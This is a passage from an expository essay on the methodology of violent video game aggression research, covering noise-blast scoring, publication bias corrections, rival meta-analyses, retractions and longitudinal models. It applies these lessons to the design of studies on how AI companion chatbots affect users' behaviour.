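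Preregistration stops researchers from switching to a more convenient score than the one they named in advance, but it doesn't show that the named score is the right one. Lobbestael and colleagues propose a standard, based on data from 423 people, that uses one average for the rounds before the opponent's first blast and another for the rounds after it. An earlier standard version of the task, proposed in 2008, had attracted only a few users by 2014.

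### Whether the task measures aggression

The main defence of artificial tasks is that the alternatives are worse. Anderson and Bushman (1997), in *External Validity of "Trivial" Experiments*, point out that researchers can't ethically provoke people into attacking each other in everyday life. Surveys of real violence avoid this problem but make it hard to separate causes, since a violent man may differ from a peaceful one in many ways besides the games he plays. Laboratory researchers can address this by assigning games at random.

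They also offer evidence that the tasks measure aggression. In their review, trait aggressiveness correlated at 0.25 with aggression in the laboratory and at 0.42 with aggression outside it. Men were more physically aggressive than women in both settings, by similar amounts (d = 0.31 and 0.40). *Laboratory Aggression and Personality Traits* (Hyatt, Zeichner and Miller, 2019) pooled 54 studies and found that people high in psychopathy, narcissism or sadism, or low in agreeableness, were somewhat more aggressive on laboratory tasks.

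Olson and Kutner (2015), in *Viewpoints and Flashpoints in the Study of Video Game Violence and Aggression*, describe research by Ferguson and Rueda in which students' scores on the noise task did not match their trait aggression or their violent acts. The pooled results still suggest that aggressive people choose somewhat louder noises. A correlation of 0.25 means the trait accounts for about 6% of the variance in the laboratory measures.

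The critics' better reply is that a task can correlate with a trait without being a good measure of *change* in that trait. Resting pulse correlates with fitness, but running upstairs raises someone's pulse without making them less fit. Similarly, a student might set louder blasts after a game because she is excited, annoyed or keen to win. Elson and colleagues cite a related argument by the psychologists Tedeschi and Quigley, who argued that hot weather makes people drink more outside the laboratory and judge others more harshly inside it, but that this does not make the two the same kind of behaviour.

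Evidence suggests that much of the behaviour in the noise task is a response to the task itself. In the role-playing study, the opponent's setting in the previous round explained, on average, 39% of the variation in the loudness a participant chose. Many participants were apparently just responding to the noise they had received. Some may also have hoped that a loud blast would put the opponent off and help them win. The questionnaire researchers use to detect aggressive motives includes this one, although it could equally be competitive.

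The task also leaves out most of what people normally do in a conflict. McCarthy and Elson imagine a participant who has just been insulted and wants to say that this is unacceptable. She can't complain, compromise or warn her opponent, so she may send a loud noise blast to express this, without wishing to hurt anybody. *Hit or Run* makes a similar criticism and introduces a task in which participants can also escape.

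McCarthy and Elson accept that a mildly unpleasant noise can count as aggression if the person delivering it intends harm, but they question how far the results generalise. Ethics committees probably wouldn't allow much more than the least harm that would be unmistakably aggressive, so laboratory studies are confined to the mildest forms of aggression.

### Games that differ in more than violence

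A comparison between a violent game and a non-violent one isolates the effect of violence only to the extent that the games are otherwise similar. A fast shooting game against skilled opponents also differs from a slow puzzle game in pace, difficulty and competition. Any of these could affect a player's mood and therefore her choice of noise. Random assignment doesn't remove these differences, because it balances only the players.

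Competition is a particular problem because the noise task is itself a contest. Olson and Kutner describe experiments in which Adachi and Willoughby separated competition from violence and measured aggression by how much hot sauce players served. Violent content alone did not increase the amount, but competitive games did, even when the researchers compared a very competitive game with little violence to a very violent one that was only moderately competitive. Competition may therefore explain some of the effects that earlier studies attributed to violence.

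Modifying a single game is a better approach. In the shooting-game experiment, the researchers changed only the weapons and deaths between versions, and ran each version at either normal speed or 140% of it, so they could distinguish an effect of violence from an effect of pace. Violence had no significant effect on the score they had originally chosen, average loudness × length (p = 0.10). But with only 21 people in each of the four conditions, they could easily have missed a small effect.

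### Participants who guess the hypothesis

A student who plays a gory game and then gets the chance to blast a stranger with noise may well guess what the study is about. McCarthy and Elson suggest that some participants who guess will act aggressively because that seems the quickest way to finish and collect their payment. This would make the game's effect on aggression look larger than it is.

Anderson and Bushman reply that the bias usually runs the other way when the behaviour is undesirable, because people who think a psychologist is judging them want to look good. Both reactions are plausible and could occur in the same study. Guessing the hypothesis distorts the results most when it is more common in one group than in the other, which seems likely here because noise blasts suggest an obvious hypothesis after a gory game but not after a puzzle game.

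Anderson and Bushman's reply also raises a problem for research on kindness. If participants want to look good, those who guess that a study is about helpfulness will be more helpful, which favours the hypothesis. The experiments with Lemmings and Tetris used a cover story about classic games to keep participants from guessing. Researchers who test whether a companion can train patience will need a cover story at least as good, especially if the app displays an affection score that rises whenever the user is patient, since that would make the hypothesis easy to guess.

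### The same faults in companion research

Companion researchers seldom use noise blasts, but they face each of these problems in another form. The scoring problem arises in the email experiment, in which people wrote to a subordinate after blaming or praising ChatGPT. Researchers could count hostile words, ask readers to rate the tone, or record whether the writer threatened punishment. A polite email that threatens dismissal would score low on the first measure and high on the last. Longer studies also let researchers choose among outcomes, because they often measure satisfaction, loneliness, time with friends and several other things. Ibrahim and colleagues limited this choice by preregistering four primary outcomes.

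Companion studies can also have mismatched control groups. Ibrahim and colleagues gave different instructions to the same model, much as Elson's team modified a single game. But their neutral chatbot both withheld flattery and offered several perspectives on the user's problem. Chatbots with different instructions may also write replies of different lengths or ask different numbers of questions. If one user answers six questions about his sister and another gets three lines of agreement, flattery is only part of the difference between their conversations.

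The student in the noise task at least does something, whereas many companion studies ask people what they intend to do, as Cheng and colleagues did when they measured willingness to repair a conflict. People often fail to act as they say they will. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that replied said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the front desk, but the gap between answers and behaviour is still striking.

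However, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions and found that behaviour changed too, by a little over half as much (d = 0.36, against 0.66 for intentions). If that ratio applied to quarrels, a chatbot that reduced users' willingness to apologise by d = 0.4 would reduce actual apologies by about d = 0.2. Many of those experiments concerned health, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Whether someone apologises also depends on the other person. The man's sister, for example, may ring first and make it easy.

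An accurate statement of intention may still be weak evidence of a disposition. If a chatbot has just told a man that he was right to hang up on his sister, his unwillingness to apologise could be a judgement about that one quarrel. To show a disposition, researchers would have to find him less willing to apologise in quarrels he had never discussed with the chatbot.

When users rate their own relationships, as they did for the satisfaction scores in the flattery study, the ratings can fall because their standards have risen or because their friends have treated them worse. The man may also be using the scale differently now that he has a chatbot to compare his sister with. Because his rating describes how she seems to him, it doesn't measure how he treats her.

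### Outcomes that are harder to fake or misread

For each of these common outcomes, there is an alternative that would be more informative:

| Common outcome | What else could explain a change | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to apologise | The chatbot's verdict on one quarrel | Whether the user apologised, over several quarrels |
| Rating of one's own friends | The friends' behaviour, or a new way of using the scale | Friends' ratings of the user, made without knowing which chatbot he had |
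| Tone of a message written minutes after a chat | Leftover mood | Tone of messages to several people weeks later, scored by a rule fixed in advance |

Friends' ratings are probably the most practical of the three. The user can't easily fake them, and in the PEACH trial friends and relatives noticed smaller increases than participants reported in themselves. But the man may tell his sister about the app, and she sees only how he behaves with her.

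Researchers have also begun to replace the imaginary opponent with a real one. In *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict*, romantic partners played the noise task face to face and could adjust only the loudness of the blast, which left researchers with fewer choices about how to score aggression. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* used a similar set-up with couples and pairs of friends, and rigged the result only when the two reacted within a tenth of a second of each other. Participants in such studies don't have to believe that a stranger is playing in the next room. But partners may blast each other as a joke, and both know that researchers are recording it.

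Researchers can also collect reports during ordinary life. *Future Directions in Aggression Research* (Hernandez Pena et al., 2026) recommends ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer short questions on their phones several times a day. The man could report whether anyone had tested his patience in the past two hours and what he did about it. He could still describe his behaviour too favourably, but he would have less to remember than if a researcher asked about the past month.

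Companion researchers could test patience in real life more easily than violent-game researchers can test aggression. No ethics committee would let researchers provoke a fistfight, but one might well approve a telephone call from a stranger who tells a long, rambling story. Participants could agree at the start to receive some unannounced calls over the following months, without knowing which callers were working for the researchers. The calls would test a participant's patience long after his last chat with the companion, in a situation he had no reason to recognise as a test. Each participant would need to receive several calls, because a single call would be weak evidence of his patience, just as one cheating test was weak evidence of a child's honesty.

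## Publication bias and the size of the game effect

Even if every researcher scored the noise task the same way, one experiment could not settle the games dispute, because the effect is small at best and a typical study has too few participants to measure it precisely. Both camps therefore rely on meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. That average is trustworthy only if the published studies are a fair sample of all the studies researchers ran. When positive results are published more often than null ones, the average is distorted, which is called publication bias.

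### How selective publication creates an effect

Suppose violent games have no effect on aggression, and many laboratories each compare 30 people who play a violent game with 30 who play a peaceful one. The d that each laboratory finds will vary around zero by chance, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of about √(2/30), or 0.26.

A difference has to be about twice its standard error to be significant at the usual 5% level, so d must reach 0.52. With no real effect, only one experiment in 40 will reach this in the predicted direction. If journals publish only those experiments, the average published d will be about 0.62, or r = 0.3, and every published study will support a false hypothesis.

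Now suppose violent games do make players slightly more aggressive, with a true d of 0.2. The same journals would publish about one experiment in nine, and the published experiments would have an average d of about 0.65. Someone who read only these journals could hardly tell a small effect from no effect.

Real bias is less extreme than this. Laboratories would have to run about 800 experiments and hide 780 of them to produce 20 positive studies of an effect that doesn't exist. But a researcher who can choose among several noise-blast scores needs far fewer attempts to find a significant result, so a literature can be badly distorted without hundreds of hidden studies.

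Publication bias also inflates effects less in larger studies. With 300 people in each group, the standard error is 0.08, a chance result becomes significant at a d of 0.16, and the published average is 0.19 instead of 0.62. Most methods for detecting publication bias test for this kind of gap between small and large studies.

### Funnel plots and corrections for bias

A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, plotted by effect size on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis, with the largest studies at the top. Without bias, the large studies cluster near the true effect and the small ones scatter on both sides of it, so the dots form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null results were not published, the lower left corner is empty. Egger's test checks whether the funnel is more lopsided than chance would explain.

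A funnel plot can have an empty corner for reasons other than publication bias. Small experiments may use stronger treatments, such as an hour of a gory game instead of ten minutes, and so have larger true effects. A funnel plot can also miss severe bias if all the studies are about the same size, because it relies on comparing small studies with large ones.

Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the missing dots. The analyst removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side until the rest look balanced, and finds their centre. The analyst then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each on the empty side, and averages the whole set. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest effects, but journals are more likely to reject results for not being significant. In the example with 30 people per group and no true effect, every published d is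 at least 0.52. The centre of the dots can't be lower than that, so trim-and-fill would still give an estimate above 0.5.

A second approach fits a line through the dots and extends it to an imaginary study so large that its standard error (SE) is zero. It comes in two versions, known as PET and PEESE:

PET: effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE

PEESE: effect = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

In both, b₀ is the corrected estimate, and more precise studies count for more. The two versions assume different things about how bias shrinks as studies grow. Here is what each would estimate if journals published only significant positive results from the experiments above:

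| True d | Published average, 30 per group | Published average, 300 per group | PET estimate | PEESE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

PET is right when there is no effect and PEESE when there is a small one, but the analyst doesn't know which is the case. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* describes the usual rule, which is to use PEESE if PET finds an effect significantly above zero, at a lenient 10% threshold, and PET otherwise. In the second row, a dozen studies might well be too few for an estimate of 0.05 to be significant, and the analyst would then report 0.05 when the true effect is 0.2. Both methods also become unreliable when the true effect varies a lot between studies.

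A third method, p-curve, uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 should be as common as those below 0.01, whereas a real effect should make the smaller ones much more common. The method can underestimate the effect if researchers tried several analyses and stopped as soon as one gave a p-value below 0.05, because this produces extra p-values just under 0.05.

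These corrections have a mixed record. PET-PEESE correctly predicted that ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, would fail to replicate. But in 2020, Kvarven and colleagues compared 15 meta-analyses with large preregistered replications of the same effects. The effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average, and none of the three corrections they tried substantially improved the estimates.

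### An average of 0.2 and an average of 0.06

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (Anderson and colleagues, 2010) pooled 381 effects from 130,296 participants in Western countries and Japan. The pooled effect for aggressive behaviour was about r = 0.2, and its direction was the same in experiments, one-time surveys and studies that followed players over time. Anderson and colleagues concluded that violent games are a causal risk factor for aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, and for reduced empathy and helping. Studies that met their quality criteria found larger effects than the rest, and a trim-and-fill analysis suggested little publication bias. In a commentary, the psychologist Rowell Huesmann wrote that they were "nailing the coffin shut on doubts" about whether the games stimulate aggression.

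Ferguson (2015) found a much smaller effect in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* He pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents, because most earlier research had used college students. Video games had a correlation of 0.06 with aggression, 0.04 with reduced prosocial behaviour, 0.04 with depressive symptoms and 0.03 with attention problems. He called all of these effects minimal, and added that publication bias was still a problem in studies of aggression.

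Part of the gap comes from how the two teams handled other causes of aggression. Ferguson used partial correlations, which remove the influence of a third factor. Boys, for example, play more violent games than girls and are also more physically aggressive. Suppose playing violent games correlates at 0.20 with aggression and 0.40 with being a boy, and aggression correlates at 0.25 with being a boy. The partial correlation between games and aggression is then:

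(0.20 − 0.40 × 0.25) / √((1 − 0.40²)(1 − 0.25²)) ≈ 0.11

Adjusting for sex alone cuts the correlation almost in half. This adjustment is sensible because playing games doesn't change a person's sex, but adjusting for something the games might change, such as a belief that insults deserve retaliation, would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

*Researchers Delve Into Data on Video Games and Aggression in Kids*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises the replies. Boxer, Groves and Docherty, and separately Rothstein and Bushman, objected that Ferguson had adjusted for different variables in different studies and had used a single coder to decide which studies qualified. Patti Valkenburg observed that his meta-analyses consistently find smaller effects than other people's, and suggested that games might affect some children much more than others. Furuya-Kanamori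 and Doi (2016), in *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts*, gave Ferguson some support on the statistical point. They reanalysed his data and argued that researchers can and should pool partial correlations if the predictors represent a similar construct. The objection about the single coder is harder to dismiss, because a strong advocate on either side could bias an average by judging which studies were good enough.

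### Reanalysing the experiments

The next challenge used Anderson's own data. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, applied the newer corrections to the 2010 collection. They found substantial bias in the experiments on aggressive behaviour and aggressive feelings. For behaviour, in the experiments that Anderson's team had rated as following best practice, the estimate depends heavily on the method:

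| Method | Estimated r | Equivalent d | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.21 | 0.43 | 140 |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.18 | 0.37 | 190 |
| PEESE | 0.15 | 0.30 | 275 |
| p-curve | 0.08 | 0.16 | 960 |
| PET | 0.02 | 0.04 | 15,500 |

The last column shows how many people an experiment would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test. Four out of five best-practice experiments had fewer than 140 participants, so most were too small even if the uncorrected figure was right.

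For aggressive feelings, the uncorrected correlation was higher, at about 0.29, but the corrections reduced it much more. *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments* (Hilgard, 2016), a conference summary of the same work, reports that the corrections reduced some effects to zero. The correlation for aggressive thoughts, about 0.22 before correction, was less affected by the corrections, and the team did not report comparable bias there, but thoughts are the outcome least closely related to how a player treats other people.

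Hilgard's team also disputed Anderson and colleagues' view that the larger effects in the best-practice experiments were a sign that the effect shows up more clearly in careful research. When Hilgard's team kept only the best-practice studies, nearly all the nonsignificant results disappeared from the funnel plot. After correction, these experiments no longer showed larger effects than the others. The most likely explanation is that the quality ratings partly selected for significant results, perhaps because people tend to look for flaws in a study when its results aren't what they expected.

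The reanalysis left the survey results largely unchanged. People who play more violent games report more aggression, and selective publication doesn't seem to explain this. But the case that games cause aggression rests mainly on the experiments, where Hilgard's team found the bias.

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson (2017) replied with their own corrections in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They removed outliers, applied a different form of trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies, and fitted a selection model, which estimates the true effect that would best explain the published results, given an assumption about how likely journals are to publish null results. Most of the corrected estimates were fairly close to the original. Kepes and colleagues conceded that "selective publishing seems to have adversely affected our cumulative knowledge" but concluded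 that it had exaggerated the effects only modestly.

Hilgard answered that several of these methods are too weak to remove the bias. Trim-and-fill has the fault described above, and even five precise studies can be subject to the same publication bias. The selection model also assumed in advance how strong the bias was, so it would correct too little if the real bias was stronger. These objections seem right, but they don't establish that the true effect is near zero. We would expect PET to give an estimate of about 0.02 if there were no effect, but also if there were a small real effect and PET corrected too much.

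A new experiment avoids the problem if it is large and the researchers publish it whatever the result. In *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* (2019), Hilgard and colleagues randomly assigned 275 male students to violent or less violent versions of a shooting game that were otherwise closely matched, and then had someone provoke them. (The digit ratio compares finger lengths, which some researchers take as a sign of testosterone before birth.) The violent version did not make players more aggressive. An experiment of this size would detect a correlation of 0.21 about 94% of the time but a correlation of 0.08 only about 26% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against Anderson's estimate, but only weak evidence against the smaller ones.

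Many other null results are weaker still. *How Much Evidence Is p > .05?* (Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2017) examined violent-game studies that had reported no effect and found that the strength of their evidence varied widely. Preregistered studies are more informative. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, which Ferguson co-wrote, observes that preregistered studies have supported the violent-game hypothesis much less often than other studies. Preregistration itself probably explains some of the difference, but sceptics may also be more willing to preregister, so the two groups of studies may differ in other ways too.

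*Video games do affect social outcomes* reports opposite effects for violent and prosocial games, which supports the habit view. Selective publication weakens this support too, because researchers predicted both effects, and publishing mainly successful predictions would produce the same pattern.

### Where the rival averages agree

Mathur and VanderWeele (2019), in *Finding Common Ground in Meta-Analysis “Wars” on Violent Video Games*, argued that the two camps agreed more than they realised. They reanalysed the collections of Anderson and Ferguson, along with a third by Prescott and colleagues that covers longer-term studies. Instead of asking whether each average was significant, they asked how the true effects in different studies were spread around it. If the effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the share above any threshold q is:

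share above q = Φ((average − q) / τ)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. After correcting for publication bias with a selection model that estimates the strength of the bias from the data, they estimated the average effect in Anderson's whole collection at 0.14. With a τ of about 0.05, the formula gives 99.7% of effects above zero, 79% above 0.10 and 12% above 0.20. Their own figures were 100%, 76% and 10%.

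If the effects in Ferguson's collection were spread equally widely around 0.06, about 88% of them would be above zero and almost none above 0.20. The two sides could then say, without contradicting each other, that there is an effect nearly everywhere and that it is nearly always trivial. Mathur and VanderWeele concluded that violent games increase aggressive behaviour in the vast majority of settings, but almost always by quite small amounts.

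The second half of that conclusion is much more secure than the first. The 0.14 comes from all of Anderson's studies together, and pooling the surveys with the experiments doesn't remove the surveys' uncertainty about cause. The claim that nearly all effects are positive also depends on the estimated spread of effects, which partly reflects how different laboratories scored and reported their results.

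Drummond and Sauer responded that effects this small have no practical importance, and that published studies of psychic powers find effects of a similar size. If the usual methods can produce such an effect for something that almost certainly doesn't exist, they can produce one for games too. Mathur answered that psychic powers were far less plausible to begin with, so the same evidence should be less persuasive for them than for games, and that a small effect can matter when hundreds of millions of people play. Both points are fair, but the comparison still shows that a small positive average isn't enough on its own to establish a cause.

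For the question about companions, change in one person matters more than an effect on a whole population. A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2% of the variance. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the person's sister would be unlikely to notice the change. Bushman himself told Scientific American's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence* that violent media are not the most important risk factor for aggression, and that provocation probably is.

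### Research since 2024

Recent meta-analyses have not resolved the disagreement. In a doctoral thesis, *Is It the Player or the Game*, Straight (2024) pooled studies of violent games and aggression and called for more research on age and culture. *Relationship of Digital Game Addiction with Aggression and Anger* (2025) addresses a related question. It reports a strong correlation (0.53) between aggression and compulsive gaming, whatever the game's content.

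That paper's results also show that a test for bias can mislead. Egger's test found no significant asymmetry for aggression, which the paper takes as a sign that bias is unlikely, but there was too little data to detect bias. The estimate for an infinitely large study ranged from −0.21 to 1.46, which includes both no association and impossible correlations above 1. For anger, the test did find asymmetry, which the paper describes as publication bias. But the small studies had found weaker associations than the large ones, the opposite of what happens when small null studies go unpublished.

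A large total sample makes an average correlation more precise but does not remove publication bias, so a small correlation can lose significance after correction. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion Regulation and Aggression*, pooled 171 studies with 252,605 participants. People who managed their emotions in healthy ways, for example by reconsidering an upsetting event, were slightly less aggressive (r = −0.09), but this correlation was no longer significant after correction with PET.

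Publication bias need not favour alarming results, either. Griffioen, Van Rooij and colleagues (2026), in *Video Games and Health*, mapped 443 reviews and meta-analyses for a project funded by the World Health Organization. In most areas, researchers looked mainly for benefits, such as better learning or rehabilitation, but research on compulsive gaming was the exception. Griffioen and colleagues suggest that the imbalance could reflect the real effects of games, publication bias or funders' priorities.

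The argument over violent games has moved to individual data sets. Teng and Bushman (2026) reanalysed a 2024 study by Lacko and colleagues and argued that its conclusions were unwarranted. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, then tried a range of alternative analyses and found that their data did not consistently support the General Aggression Model. In Quillette's *Bad Data Analysis and Psychology's Replication Crisis* (2019), Ferguson describes how he and John Wang preregistered a new analysis of the data behind a 2014 paper and found no link between aggressive games and later aggression. When two competent teams can get different answers from the same data, choosing which analysis to publish can bias a literature as much as choosing which study to publish.

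### Retractions

Some published results had problems that a funnel plot would not reveal. In 2017 the journal *Communication Research* retracted "Boom, Headshot!", an experiment by Whitaker and Bushman. The paper had reported that people who played a violent shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller later hit a mannequin's head more often with a realistic gun. Patrick Markey and Malte Elson had found irregularities in some of the variables. A committee at Ohio State University recommended retraction because the original records needed to check the values were no longer available.

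The retraction doesn't show that the claim was false. Bushman published a new experiment in 2019 with a similar result. People aimed at the head more often after playing a game that rewarded headshots. This is one of the few game experiments to test reward itself. But it measured a skill rather than a disposition, and the shooting test came straight after the game, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

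Hilgard found other cases by looking for suspiciously strong results. *Gifted Child Quarterly* retracted a 2016 paper on violent cartoons and children's performance on verbal tasks after he questioned its implausibly large effects and the co-authors could not reach the colleague who had collected the data. *Youth & Society* retracted two papers by Qian Zhang and colleagues, one on a violent game and one on violent films. Hilgard had noticed that their experiments each reported about 3,000 participants, far more than is usual for laboratory work, and that some of the statistics were inconsistent with each other.

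In 2021 he turned this intuition into a method. He proposed that researchers measure the largest effect a test can plausibly show by creating a situation in which the answer should be obvious. If 15 minutes of a game appears to change people's answers more than that situation does, something is probably wrong with the study.

All of these papers came out after 2010, so they can't have inflated Anderson's average, and they are a tiny fraction of the literature. In each case, reviewers and editors missed the problems, and outsiders found them after publication, usually by asking for the data. Many older studies have no data available to check.

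### What a young literature should expect

Publication bias is likely in research on AI companions because many of the studies are small, the public is eager for results, and lawmakers are already drafting bills. A finding that a chatbot makes people cruel will attract more attention than a finding that it has no effect.

The email experiment had only about 38 people in each condition, so a difference had to reach a d of about 0.46 to be significant. If the true effect of blaming a chatbot were 0.2, and only significant positive results from experiments like this one were published, the published effects would average nearly 0.6. The observed d of 0.7 therefore doesn't look very different from what a small effect and selective publication would produce. The flattery study's small effects are more believable than the email experiment's large one, because it had about 340 people per condition,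 enough to detect differences of about 0.15, and Ibrahim and colleagues reported their null results along with the others.

Companies are another source of selection, because they hold the records of what users say and how long they talk, and can decide which findings to release. Griffioen and colleagues warn of this in the games industry, citing selective publication by tobacco and pharmaceutical firms. An app maker has an obvious reason to publish a study in which its users become kinder and to withhold one in which they become more demanding.

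Statistical corrections can't do much about publication bias in this field yet. They need many studies of varied sizes that measure roughly the same thing, and companion researchers have so far produced a handful of experiments on satisfaction, loneliness, apologies and the tone of emails. Registered reports are more promising because they can prevent the bias. A journal accepts the study on its design, before anyone knows the results, and commits to publishing it either way. Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that psychologists' predictions are right 96% of the time.

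A reader can discount a striking result by combining it with what is already known. Suppose the games literature suggests that a companion is unlikely to change behaviour by more than 0.4 in either direction, so that plausible effects have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around zero. The email experiment's estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.24. The weight on this result is then 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.24²), or about 0.41, and the best guess for the true effect is 0.41 × 0.7, or about 0.29. This assumes the experiment would have been published whatever its result. If a null result would have gone unpublished, the best guess is lower.

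## Whether game effects last and reach life outside the laboratory

Most game experiments can't show whether an effect lasts. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, found that participants in the experiments covered by two major meta-analyses had played for a median of 15 minutes. Researchers usually tested them straight afterwards, and Kühn's team suspects that any effect fades within another 15 minutes. The evidence on longer effects comes from surveys that follow young people over time, a few experiments in which people played for weeks, and crime statistics.

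### Young people followed for months or years

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, pooled 24 studies that measured violent game play and then, three months to four years later, physical aggression. The studies had more than 17,000 participants, with average ages from 9 to 19. Every estimate was adjusted for how aggressive participants were at the start.

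Participants who played violent games more became slightly more aggressive than their earlier aggression scores predicted. The standardised coefficient β was 0.11, meaning that someone one standard deviation above average in violent play later scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on aggression than an average player who had started out equally aggressive. When Prescott and colleagues included all the other factors that the studies had adjusted for, β fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.10). They found no evidence of publication bias.

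In Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?*, Ferguson objects that an effect of 0.08 is essentially meaningless. It accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression, and he thinks flaws in the studies could have produced even that. Jay Hull, a co-author of the meta-analysis, replies with figures from an earlier study of his, which found an effect of about the same size. It tracked children who had not been sent to the principal's office in the previous month. Over the next eight months, 4.8% of those who rarely played violent games were sent there, compared with 9% of those who played them often.

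Hull is right that an effect can explain very little variance and still matter. A school would notice a difference of four children in every hundred. But his figures may not show an effect of games. A child who fights every few months would usually have a clean record for any one month. If such children also like violent games, frequent players would get into more trouble even if the games had no effect on them.

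*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.06 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08). That interval overlaps with Prescott and colleagues' adjusted estimate, so the two teams disagree more about what the effect means than about its size. Ferguson and his co-authors had decided in advance to treat correlations below 0.10 as too small to be practically meaningful. They report that one reviewer wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another wanted about 0.2.

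Two of their other results are more damaging to the idea of a lasting effect. Studies with longer gaps between surveys found slightly smaller effects, whereas an effect that builds up should grow. The average effect was also only 0.03 in studies that used a standardised measure of aggression, compared with 0.11 in the rest. In the ten studies that followed the most good practices, it was 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This last analysis was exploratory, and sceptics chose what counted as good practice, just as Anderson's team had chosen the criteria by which better studies found larger effects. However, outsiders can at least easily check whether a study used a standardised measure.

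Even if the β of 0.08 were undisputed, it would not show that the effect lasts, because most of these young people presumably kept playing between surveys.

### Stable differences that look like change

Researchers adjust for earlier aggression to remove differences that existed before the study, but this removes only part of them, because a single survey is an imperfect measure of how aggressive someone usually is. Suppose a boy who often gets into fights has a quiet month before the first survey. By the second survey he is back to normal, so he appears to have become more aggressive. If boys like him tend to play violent games, the games will appear to have caused the increase.

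The size of this error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose games have no effect, but stable differences between people produce the same correlation r between play and aggression at every survey. If aggression at one survey correlates at s with aggression at the next, the usual adjustment gives:

β = r(1 − s) / (1 − r²)

Anderson and colleagues found a pooled correlation (r) of about 0.2. If s is two thirds, β is 0.067 / 0.96, or about 0.07. If s is one half, β is about 0.10. Stable differences alone could therefore produce an estimate as large as Prescott and colleagues' 0.08. Adjusting for factors such as sex and family background reduces this problem only to the extent that they capture whatever makes some young people both more aggressive and keener on violent games.

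An s of two thirds is realistic for some traits. *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* found that stable differences between adolescents accounted for 65% to 71% of the variation in measures such as empathy and helpfulness. A model that ignored those differences fitted the data poorly.

The usual remedy is a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. As *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* explains, it splits each score into the person's typical level and the deviation from that level on a particular occasion. Researchers can then ask whether someone who plays more than *he* usually does is later more aggressive than *he* usually is. Here is an invented example with two boys:

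| Boy | Usual weekly play | Play at this survey | Deviation | Aggression at next survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | 10 hours | 12 hours | +2 | 6 |
| Leo | 10 hours | 8 hours | −2 | 6 |
| Max | 2 hours | 4 hours | +2 | 3 |
| Max | 2 hours | 0 hours | −2 | 3 |

Hours of play correlate at about 0.9 with later aggression across the four rows, because Leo both plays more and fights more than Max. The deviations don't correlate with later aggression, because neither boy is more aggressive after playing more than usual.

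The 2024 study by Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, whose conclusions Teng and Bushman dispute, used a model of this kind. It surveyed about 3,000 Czech adolescents several times. Those who generally played violent games more were also generally more aggressive, but playing them more than usual did not predict a later rise in aggression. We would expect this if aggressive adolescents choose violent games and the games don't change them.

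A simpler method is to subtract each person's first score from the last. *Problematic gaming in occasional, low, intermediate or heavy use gamers* used this method to relate changes in weekly gaming hours to changes in problem gaming in a panel of Singapore schoolchildren. Subtraction also removes a child's usual level, but it can't show which change came first. Many researchers still use the older model, which doesn't separate differences between people from changes within a person. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a three-wave study of Chinese junior high school students, is an example.

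Models that separate stable differences between people from changes within each person are good at detecting short-term changes, but they could miss a lasting change that happened before the surveys began. This matters a lot for a question about dispositions. If games made Leo more aggressive at 11 and the surveys began when he was 13, the change is already part of his usual level, and the model treats it as a stable difference. These models also have less statistical power than the number of participants suggests, because they use only the variation that is not stable.

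### Teenagers rated by their carers

Many surveys ask the same teenager how violent his games are and how aggressive he is. Teenagers who exaggerate both answers for fun will then create a false correlation. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) avoided this by asking 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds about their games and an equal number of their carers about the teenagers' behaviour. The teenagers named the three games they had played most in the past month and said how long they spent on each. A coder who didn't know the study's purpose looked up whether the European ratings board had labelled each game violent. The carers rated the teenagers' conduct over the same month, for example whether they often fought with or bullied other children.

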